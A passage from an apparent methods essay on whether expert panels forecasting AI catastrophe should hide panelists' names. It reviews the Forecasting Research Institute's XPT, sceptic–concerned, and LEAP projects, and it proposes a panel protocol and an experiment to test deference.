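Sackman also thought that anonymity could conceal a narrow choice of panelists, since it is easier to recruit colleagues and acquaintances than strangers. He cites a 1973 Delphi study of multinational computer systems whose investigators admitted that their 56 eminent panelists, most of them active in the field, were probably biased towards promoting it. He wanted investigators to prove that their anonymous panels were not just a small elite.

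These complaints are serious, but a panel can address them without showing names beside the estimates while it works, because accountability depends mostly on what other people can find out afterwards, whereas deference depends on what panelists know about each other before they give their final answers.

An organiser should at least let the facilitator keep the names, so that the facilitator can question a panelist about a strange answer and calculate performance weights. This does little to make the facilitator accountable, though, and Sackman thought directors should answer for flaws in their methods and for overstating their results.

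Publishing the list of members addresses Sackman's complaint about elites, because readers can see who was on the panel, who was missing and what interests the members shared. If the organiser publishes it only after the last round, panelists can answer without knowing who else is taking part. Members still don't have to defend their individual estimates, but they do lend their reputations to the exercise, and Sackman wanted them to be accountable for doing so.

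The organiser can also make the facilitator accountable by keeping a confidential record of every answer and comment with its author's name. An independent auditor could then check whether the facilitator copied the estimates correctly, applied the agreed weights and summarised both sides of an argument fairly. The auditor could also check whether a panelist with a financial interest had an unusually large effect on the result.

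Publishing each panelist's answers under her name at a later date would let the public see who had been right. But if a panelist knows that her estimate of 2 percent will be published under her name next year, she may move it towards the consensus now. Delayed publication may therefore bring back the fear of disapproval that anonymity was meant to remove. An audit by someone who keeps the names confidential should cause much less of that fear.

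Some researchers compromise by publishing individual answers under codes. Nane and Cooke print results for each of the 20 experts in the ice-sheet study, labelled only by number, so readers can see how far the experts differed and whether one of them was unusual. Publishing the answers themselves this way also lets outsiders recalculate the group's estimate with different weights. But on a small panel whose members are publicly listed, colleagues may recognise an expert by an extreme answer, so the organiser should tell panelists before the first round exactly what will be published.

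## How have panels on AI catastrophe used anonymity?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American organisation, has run the best-documented panels on AI catastrophe. It ran a large tournament in 2022 and, in 2023, a small project that paired people who disagreed about AI risk. Since 2025 it has also run a standing panel that answers new questions in waves. All three collect individual estimates with written reasons, but none is a Delphi panel.

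### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI held the tournament, known as the XPT, from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. It recruited 80 experts, 32 of them specialists in AI, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Participants gave their own estimates, worked in teams and exchanged arguments with the other group. FRI awarded prizes for good rationales.

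The XPT asked about two levels of disaster. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, a "catastrophe" had to kill more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median probabilities that AI would cause each by 2100:

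| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts' median probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

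Participants apparently knew only some of the other members. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, as saying he knew of only a small fraction of the 169 participants because of how the organisers had divided the tournament. This amounts to partial anonymity of membership, but it may just have been a by-product of working in teams.

XPT participants probably saw a name, or at least a screen name, beside each rationale. FRI chose some people for its next project because other XPT participants had noticed the quality of their rationales, which would have been hard to do if the rationales were unsigned.

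Participants could see the division between experts and superforecasters. Nobody will know for decades whether forecasts for 2100 were right, so FRI used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions. Participants predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and scored higher the closer they came. They therefore had to think about what each group believed. The social identity model predicts that anonymity can strengthen loyalty to a group in these conditions. One participant later wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn.

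Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting what superforecasters would say, but no better at predicting what experts would say. FRI's researchers thought this might be because superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. If so, they could have followed their group's usual view without seeing any names.

Karger and colleagues suggest that the lack of movement is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, rather than sifting it impartially, and felt freer to do so when an outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

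Famous people outside the panel may also have influenced its estimates, and hiding panelists' names from each other would not have prevented this. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 percent, and participants also saw the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10 percent. One participant, whose estimate for extinction was 22 percent, suspected that others had treated 10 percent as the extreme and had not wanted to go above it.

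The two sides may also have failed to persuade each other for more mundane reasons. McCluskey complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, when he would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements. Another participant recalled that the two groups exchanged views only after months of work, and that posting on the forum was optional at that stage.

McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. If other superforecasters felt the same way, they had little reason to defer to the experts, whether or not the experts were anonymous.

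### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people and a much narrower subject. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

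The panelists estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's annual output below $1 trillion or its population below 1 million for at least a million years. This threshold differs from both thresholds in the XPT.

Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Rosenberg and colleagues do not say in their description of the method whether the forum displayed real names. However, every two weeks each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other camp, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. After an hour of this, a participant could probably recognise the other person's arguments on the forum even without a real name attached.

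Participants were not anonymous to the facilitators, who moderated and recorded about 35 of the calls. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended people for the concerned group and so could probably guess some of its members.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) took more care to hide participants' identities from the public. In the published report, sceptics have aliases beginning with the letters A to K, and concerned participants have aliases beginning with P to Z. FRI also changed quotations to American English so that spelling would not identify anyone. Forecasters are likewise listed by alias and camp in the project's data, which FRI keeps in its *adversarial-collab* repository.

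The published aliases therefore let readers follow what each person argued but not look up that person's rank or reputation. Without that information, outsiders cannot run the test for deference described earlier, which compares movement towards senior and junior colleagues. FRI could run it on its own records.

The estimates at the beginning and end of the project were:

| Measure | Sceptics, beginning | Sceptics, end | Concerned, beginning | Concerned, end |
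|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it is unclear whether they moved towards the concerned group. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed an estimate only to correct a typo. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one.

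The amount of convergence also depends on the scale used to measure it. In percentage points, the gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about 20 percent, from 24.9 to 19.88. Almost all of that change came from the concerned group, because the other group's forecasts were near zero and had very little room to move on this scale.

Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are a more even scale for small probabilities because a given step always multiplies the odds by the same factor. The concerned group's median odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the sceptics' rose by about a fifth. The gap between the median log-odds shrank by only 8 percent, from 5.81 to 5.34.

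Averaging log-odds has its own drawback, because a single tiny estimate can have a large effect on the result. Suppose the sceptic who began at 0.0000001 percent finished at 0.0001 percent. If a facilitator averaged the log-odds of all 11 sceptics, that change alone would nearly double the group's odds, even though both figures are practically zero. The change might also just be the corrected typing error.

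Even in the concerned group, most of the movement was not a response to the sceptics. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because public opinion had shifted, culminating in a statement by most of the field's leading figures. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought an AI takeover without an existential catastrophe was more likely, and one gave no reason.

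Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, which gave them a chance to defer to people with prestigious jobs. Their median estimate barely moved, which is some evidence against strong deference. But FRI had recruited them from people who had kept their estimates low through months of argument in the XPT, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade.

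Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most on average. For both camps, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that this could reflect a desire for peers' approval (normative influence), but they think it more likely that participants treat their peers' views as evidence (informational influence).

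A peer-reviewed version of the study appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's current panel, LEAP, is much larger and follows its members over time. Its early waves included 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy, as well as computer scientists and people from industry. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answered. FRI names some of the policy experts' employers, including RAND and Brookings, which gives readers some idea of the panel's standing without identifying who gave which answer.

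LEAP focuses more on the pace and effects of AI than on extinction. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), for example, the median expert gives a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues also analyse 1.7 million words of rationales. They find that about half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

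Some LEAP questions ask panelists to predict one another's answers, such as what share of the panel will say at the end of 2030 that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress best describes what has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) originally reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23 percent, as the probability of that scenario. In the comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a reader objected that nobody had asked panelists for such a probability. FRI then changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

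The distinction matters for anonymity because a panelist who expects rapid progress, but thinks most of her colleagues won't recognise it, should give a low answer. An outsider could easily mistake this for conformity, although she is answering the question she was asked. Giving her estimate privately means she doesn't have to agree with her colleagues, but this question still requires her to consider their opinions.

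In the eighth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel for the first time repeated a question from the first wave, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists also forecast when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) would arrive, and how AI would progress in the near term on a benchmark that measures the length of tasks it can complete.

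FRI publishes median answers labeled by group, and panelists can read them. A panelist who answers a repeated question may therefore have seen what "experts" and "superforecasters" said the year before. If the panel's estimates converge over several waves, the published results could be part of the reason, even if FRI never shows members each other's answers during a wave.

### What the three panels hid

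The table compares the projects in the terms used for Delphi and IDEA. "Unclear" means that the evidence above does not settle the matter.

| Feature | XPT | Sceptics and concerned | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 80 experts and 89 superforecasters | 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts | Several groups of experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public |
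| Did members know who else was taking part? | Partly; at least one knew of only a small fraction | Partly; they met people from the other camp on video | Unclear |
| Names on estimates and arguments | Rationales probably had real names or screen names; estimates unclear | Unclear on the forum; arguments not anonymous on calls | Unclear |
| Group labels | Participants predicted each group's forecasts; published medians labelled | Camps known throughout; published medians labelled | Published medians labelled |
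| Published | Group medians and arguments | Individual forecasts and quotations under aliases, with camps shown | Group results and an analysis of rationales |

Group labels are the most consistent feature, since the reports of all three projects identified which group gave each median. In the first two projects, participants also knew about the division while they worked. The labels help readers see how experts and superforecasters differ. But researchers could not isolate the effect of the labels in trials of labelled feedback on health care panels, and nobody seems to have tested it on an AI panel.

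### Would anonymity make estimates move more or less?

Anonymity can make estimates move more or less, depending on which pressure it removes. The lack of movement in the XPT and its successor is therefore not clear evidence that the two sides judged independently.

Anonymity can work as intended for two panellists and still make one's estimate move further and the other's move less. Suppose a concerned researcher begins at 25 percent, and the sceptics' arguments convince her that 10 percent is right. Under her own name she might report 20 percent so as not to let her allies down, but anonymously she can report 10. Now suppose a junior sceptic begins at 0.1 percent and hears nothing that persuades him. He might report 1 percent under his own name to avoid contradicting a famous scientist, but he can stay at 0.1 if his estimate is anonymous.

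Little movement in the estimates could therefore mean that nobody felt any pressure, that loyalty to each camp kept people from changing their estimates, or that they found the other side's arguments weak. In the XPT, tired participants may have stopped reading the arguments. Sometimes opposing pressures cancel out, so the estimate stays the same even though names had an effect.

Convergence would be just as ambiguous. If both camps had settled on 5 percent in 2023, they might have deferred to the most confident speakers or learned something from each other or from the release of GPT-4. Even a well-designed anonymous panel should converge when its members receive the same convincing evidence.

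A group's median can also change because members drop out, even if nobody revises an estimate. After the XPT, 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts answered a follow-up survey. In the tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225 percent among these superforecasters and 2 percent among these experts, compared with 0.38 percent and 3 percent for their full groups. If everyone else had dropped out before the final round, both groups would have seemed to become less worried. Dropping out was common in the XPT, especially among experts, so researchers need to follow the same individuals from start to finish.

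When questions have resolved, researchers can check whether the people who changed their forecasts were the ones who should have. The XPT offers a little evidence of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. This gives neither group much reason to defer to the other. It also can't show which group's forecasts of extinction by 2100 are more accurate, because the two groups often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about the long run.

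No panel on AI risk seems to have randomized whether members saw each other's names, so the results of the three FRI projects cannot show whether anonymity made the estimates better or worse.

### Surveys without feedback

One-shot surveys avoid the problem of influence within a panel. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed people who publish at major machine learning conferences. The respondents are in effect a statistical group. Each fills in a questionnaire alone and submits it without seeing the other answers, so they can't move towards a famous colleague's estimate.

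Survey respondents can still influence each other outside the survey. Many AI researchers have read the same books and know what prominent colleagues think, and anyone who has seen the results of an earlier survey knows roughly what the median answer was. Their errors may be related even though they answer alone. A survey also gives nobody the chance to correct a misunderstanding, and such corrections were one of the clearer benefits of discussion in the reef experiment.

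Who chooses to answer may affect the results more than anonymity does. Only 17 percent of the people invited to AI Impacts' 2022 survey responded. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part, and keeping answers private does not correct for that. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had a similar problem. About 42 percent of its experts, but only 9 percent of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common.

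The format of a question can also greatly change the answers when panelists can't see one another's. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent in one version and 1 in 15 million in another, a 750,000-fold difference. One version asked for percentages and the other for odds, and they gave different examples of probabilities. One FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected experts and superforecasters to be less sensitive to such changes, but even a small fraction of the effect would be larger than the movement between the first and last medians in the 2023 project.

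Comparing a survey with the XPT therefore cannot show how feedback or anonymity affects estimates, because the participants and questions also differ. The XPT counted extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived, while AI Impacts has also asked about permanent and severe disempowerment. A survey might produce a higher figure than the XPT because respondents were thinking of a future in which billions of people are alive but no longer in control.

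## What should a panel on AI catastrophe do with this evidence?

Most experiments on anonymity asked students or strangers questions whose answers researchers could check. A panel on AI catastrophe consists of specialists who often know each other's views, and nobody can check its main answer in time for the result to be useful. An organiser therefore has to work out which findings still apply.

### What carries over

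Findings about how people influence each other probably apply better to a panel on AI catastrophe than findings about accuracy do. People who have written down an answer resist a majority more, and panelists tend to move towards a large majority, even on questions with no right answer. But resisting the majority improves estimates only if the majority is wrong often enough. Nobody knows whether most AI experts are right about catastrophe, so less conformity could make a panel's estimate better or worse.

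Whoever is right, private first estimates also record what each panelist thinks alone. Anyone can average these estimates after the panel has finished, but nobody can recover them if the panelists see each other's answers before recording their own.

Feedback also seems to help more when panelists know something about the question. Rowe and Wright describe an experiment by Riggs in which students forecast the point spread in college football games. Delphi improved their forecasts more for a game they had more information about. No expert has seen an AI catastrophe, but some know a lot about parts of the problem, such as how easily people bypass a model's safeguards.

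An organiser can use that knowledge by splitting the question into smaller ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an IDEA exercise in which experts see a model of how a harm might come about, estimate each of its parameters and give their reasons. These smaller questions are closer to the ones in the experiments, but they take a lot of work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a single model of ransomware attacks requires 50 estimates from each expert, and the process takes weeks or months. Even good estimates of a model's parameters won't account for a route to catastrophe that the model leaves out.

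Names may matter more among AI experts than they did among students, because a panelist may one day need a job, a grant or a favourable review from someone else on the panel. Identities are also harder to hide. Some experts have publicly stated their probability of catastrophe, and many have argued the same position for years. If only one member is known for saying 50 percent and the graph shows a single estimate at that figure, a codename won't hide who gave it.

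The experts also belong to opposed camps. At the end of the 2023 project that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, the concerned group's median estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. The best evidence on whether to label such camps comes from American politics. In *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) asked liberals and conservatives to forecast the extent of Arctic sea ice from a NASA graph. In mixed groups of 40, each person saw the average answer of four others and could revise twice. Some groups saw only the averages, while others also saw party logos or the four people's ideology.

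Without political cues, both sides became better at predicting whether the ice would shrink, and the gap between them disappeared. Guilbeault and colleagues conclude that the cues can significantly reduce this learning. The size of the errors tells a less tidy story, though. The supplement to *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* gives the average reduction in error, in millions of square kilometres:

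| What people saw | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Averages only | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Averages and party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Averages and others' ideology | 0.57 | 0.58 |

On this measure, labels made no difference to conservatives. Liberals improved more with labels, although one unusual group partly accounts for their small improvement without them. The experiment used a single question and participants recruited online. *A political spectrograph*, another randomised comparison, found that telling people a speaker's party hardly changed how they rated the ideology of the speaker's statements. The case for hiding camps is therefore weak, but leaving the labels out of the early rounds has little downside.

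It is also unclear how much a panel gains from including both camps. By the last round, 88 percent of conservatives in the mixed groups without cues predicted the right direction for the ice, compared with 71 percent in five all-conservative groups. But *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) found that exchanging answers could make even one-party groups more accurate. An AI panel should probably include both camps anyway, because a panel from only one camp would tell readers little about the other's reasons.

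### Nine estimates and no new evidence

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe span a far wider range than those of most quantities in the experiments, so their average is very sensitive to convergence. Suppose nine panelists give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent. The facilitator shows them the median, 5 percent, and each panelist moves halfway towards it in log-odds.

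The panelist at 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and the median has log-odds of ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94. Halfway between them is −1.47, which converts back to 18.7 percent. By the same rule, the panelist at 0.1 percent moves up to 0.7 percent. The last column of the table shows the results if the facilitator had shown the panel its mean instead.

| | First round | After moving halfway to the median | After moving halfway to the mean |
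|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Median | 5.0% | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| Mean | 13.2% | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| Average log-odds, as a probability | 4.2% | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| Highest estimate | 50% | 18.7% | 28.0% |
| Panelists at 20% or more | 3 | 0 | 2 |

When the feedback is the median, the mean falls by almost half, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Each panelist moves the same fraction of the way toward the median in log-odds, but the highest estimate falls by 31 percentage points while the lowest rises by less than one. The average of the log-odds rises slightly, and the median doesn't change. A facilitator could therefore truthfully report that the panel had become less worried, more worried or no different, depending on which average they chose.

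The choice of feedback also affects the result. If the facilitator shows the mean, the same people with the same first answers end with a median of 8.2 percent instead of 5 percent.

Real panels may move much less than this. If each panelist moved only a tenth of the way to the median, the mean would fall to 11.6 percent. But even a small shift can matter if it moves the mean across a round number that readers care about. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts in late 2025. They report that the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10 percent for 18 of 24 risks, assuming current practices continued. "Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

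Saeri and colleagues describe 10 percent as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. Convergence could also move a risk across it, as in the example, where the mean starts above 10 percent and ends below it. Readers need to see both the distribution from before the feedback and the final one, and the facilitator should choose which average to use before collecting any answers.

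### A protocol for the panel

Each step below is labeled with the kind of support it has. "Experiment" means researchers have compared the step with an alternative. "Analogy" means the evidence comes from a different kind of task or group. "Argument" means the case for the step rests on reasoning. Nobody has tested any of the steps on a panel estimating the risk of AI catastrophe.

1. Collect a private estimate and a written rationale before panelists see anyone else's. *Support: experiment.* Writing an answer down first reduced copying far more than anonymity did in Deutsch and Gerard's study, though the majority there was always wrong. Rowe and Wright recommend asking for frequencies instead of probabilities or odds, with checks for consistency. A facilitator could ask for the number of catastrophes in 100,000 futures like ours and, separately, for a percentage, then query any mismatch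 in private.

2. Show the rationales before any numbers, and let panelists revise. *Support: experiment for giving reasons, argument for the order.* In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, people who saw reasons without averages improved most. But Rowe and Wright themselves recommend showing an average along with everyone's reasons, and nobody seems to have tested reasons first and numbers later. Saeri and colleagues showed histograms together with de-identified comments, so a busy panelist could have looked at the graph and skipped the reasons. The facilitator should condense the rationales and remove estimates, claims to status and recognisable turns of phrase.

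3. Then show all the estimates on a log-odds scale, without names or codenames. *Support: analogy.* Saeri and colleagues describe less conformity and weaker status effects as advantages of Delphi, but the evidence that hiding names produces them comes mainly from line-judging and computer-supported meetings. A full distribution lets a panelist see that she has company at 20 percent, which a median of 5 percent would hide. On an ordinary percentage scale, estimates of 0.1 and 1 percent would be almost indistinguishable.

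4. Leave out camp labels until panelists have revised again. *Support: analogy, and weak.* The facilitator can then reveal how each camp answered and collect a last private estimate. Any change at this point might be a response to the labels, although it might also come from another chance to think. Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds in the hope of forcing agreement when panelists have fundamental reasons to differ.

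5. Publish the first and final distributions for the same people. *Support: argument.* *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, a review of Delphi studies in clinical research, points out that dropout can make the final consensus look stronger than it is. The facilitator should also say how many panelists raised their estimates, how many lowered them and how many left. The Forecasting Research Institute went further after its 2023 project and published individual forecasts under aliases, though that is riskier when the members are publicly listed.

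6. List the members after the last round, without their answers. *Support: argument.* *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation*, a plan for a Delphi panel on tic disorders in children, combines secret membership during the rounds with a full list on publication. Saeri and colleagues let experts choose whether to be named, and some declined. That is considerate, but readers can't then check the whole panel for shared interests. An organiser who wants a complete list should ask for consent before the first round.

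7. Ask short-term questions that will resolve soon. *Support: argument.* These can show whether the panel's revisions tend to improve its forecasts. They can also reveal shared blind spots. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts in the 2022 tournament had given AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3 percent. AI systems reached it that July.

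For now, a panel should not give members extra weight on catastrophe because they scored well on short-term questions. Participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Weighting panelists by their scores on these questions would therefore assume that their skill carries over to catastrophe, which nobody has shown. The median of all participants' short-term forecasts, by contrast, was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

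### The case for signing the arguments

An organiser could reasonably depart from this protocol by keeping the estimates anonymous but putting names on the arguments. Some of the most useful evidence about AI comes from people who have seen things that others can't check, such as how an unreleased model behaved in testing. Knowing who made such a claim helps the other panellists judge how much to believe it, as with the engineer and the safety valve.

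The experiments don't give strong reasons to object to a panel without anonymity. On average, making comments anonymous did not measurably change the quality of group decisions, and nominal groups, whose members argue openly, have been about as accurate as Delphi panels.

Anonymity that fails for only some panelists may be worse than no anonymity. On an AI panel, long-standing members might recognise who wrote half the rationales while newcomers recognise none and don't realise that others can. A facilitator can check for this after the final round by asking panelists to guess who wrote each rationale. On a panel of nine, each panelist would be choosing among eight others, so random guesses would be right one time in eight. If panelists are right 60 percent of the time, the next panel might as well put names on its rationales.

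The main drawback of signing an argument is that it commits the author to a position and often reveals her estimate. As a compromise, the organiser could circulate unsigned rationales first, then hold a signed discussion before the final private estimate. Panellists would then have at least one chance to judge the arguments without knowing who wrote them. Unsigned arguments seem the better default for a large panel with many newcomers whose writing nobody recognises. In a small group of well-known specialists, signing them is probably more honest.

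### Testing names on AI experts

A direct test would randomly assign groups of experts to see feedback with or without names and keep everything else the same, with all experts giving their final estimates privately. Before the first round, the researchers would identify a high-status member of each group, using peer ratings like those in Burgman and colleagues' workshops.

The main outcome would be how far, in log-odds, the others moved towards that person's first estimate, beyond any movement towards the group as a whole. If they moved further when they could see her name, anonymity would have reduced deference. To find out whether anonymity also improved accuracy, the researchers would need to include some short-term questions, whose answers would soon show whether the extra movement was towards the truth.

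Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, with an 80 percent chance of success and the usual 5 percent significance level. If everyone's movement were independent, each arm of the experiment would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63 people,

or 64 with a small correction for estimating the standard deviation.

But people in the same group read the same arguments, so the changes in their estimates will be related. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the total variation that lies between groups. If it is 0.1 and groups have eight members, the researchers must multiply the sample by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.7. That makes about 109 people per arm, which rounds up to 14 full groups of eight, or 112 people per arm and 224 altogether.

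Even this is slightly too few, because the high-status member can't move towards her own estimate, so each group supplies only seven useful measurements. That raises the requirement to 15 groups per arm, or 240 people in total, including 30 eminent enough for others to defer to.

AI risk is a small field for an experiment of that size. Saeri and colleagues recruited from 37 countries and defined expertise broadly, yet only 214 people completed all three rounds. Only 125 of their 272 experts said they had expertise in AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, about 20 percent completed the survey. At that rate, finding 240 participants would take roughly 1,200 invitations. Graefe and Armstrong, who could recruit from a university's students, had only 11 groups for each method.

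The experts are also likely to know people in the other arm, and may already have read the eminent members' estimates. Both would make the difference between the arms harder to detect, as would a smaller effect. To detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, the researchers would need about four times as many people, and there may well not be that many suitable experts willing to take part.

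A cheaper design would avoid live groups. Guilbeault and colleagues used a similar design in a follow-up experiment, in which everyone saw the same four answers in the same order but only some people saw a political ideology beside each one. For AI, researchers could ask several well-known experts to record real estimates and rationales and agree to have them shown under their names. Other experts would give a private estimate, read the same recorded answers with or without the names, and answer again. Because these participants would never interact, researchers could randomise individuals instead of groups, and about 128 participants would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation.

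This version would not capture effects that build up over several rounds of live discussion, and researchers would still have to rewrite arguments that reveal who made them. But it would isolate the effect of names, and an organisation with a standing panel, such as the Forecasting Research Institute, could add it to an existing wave of questions.
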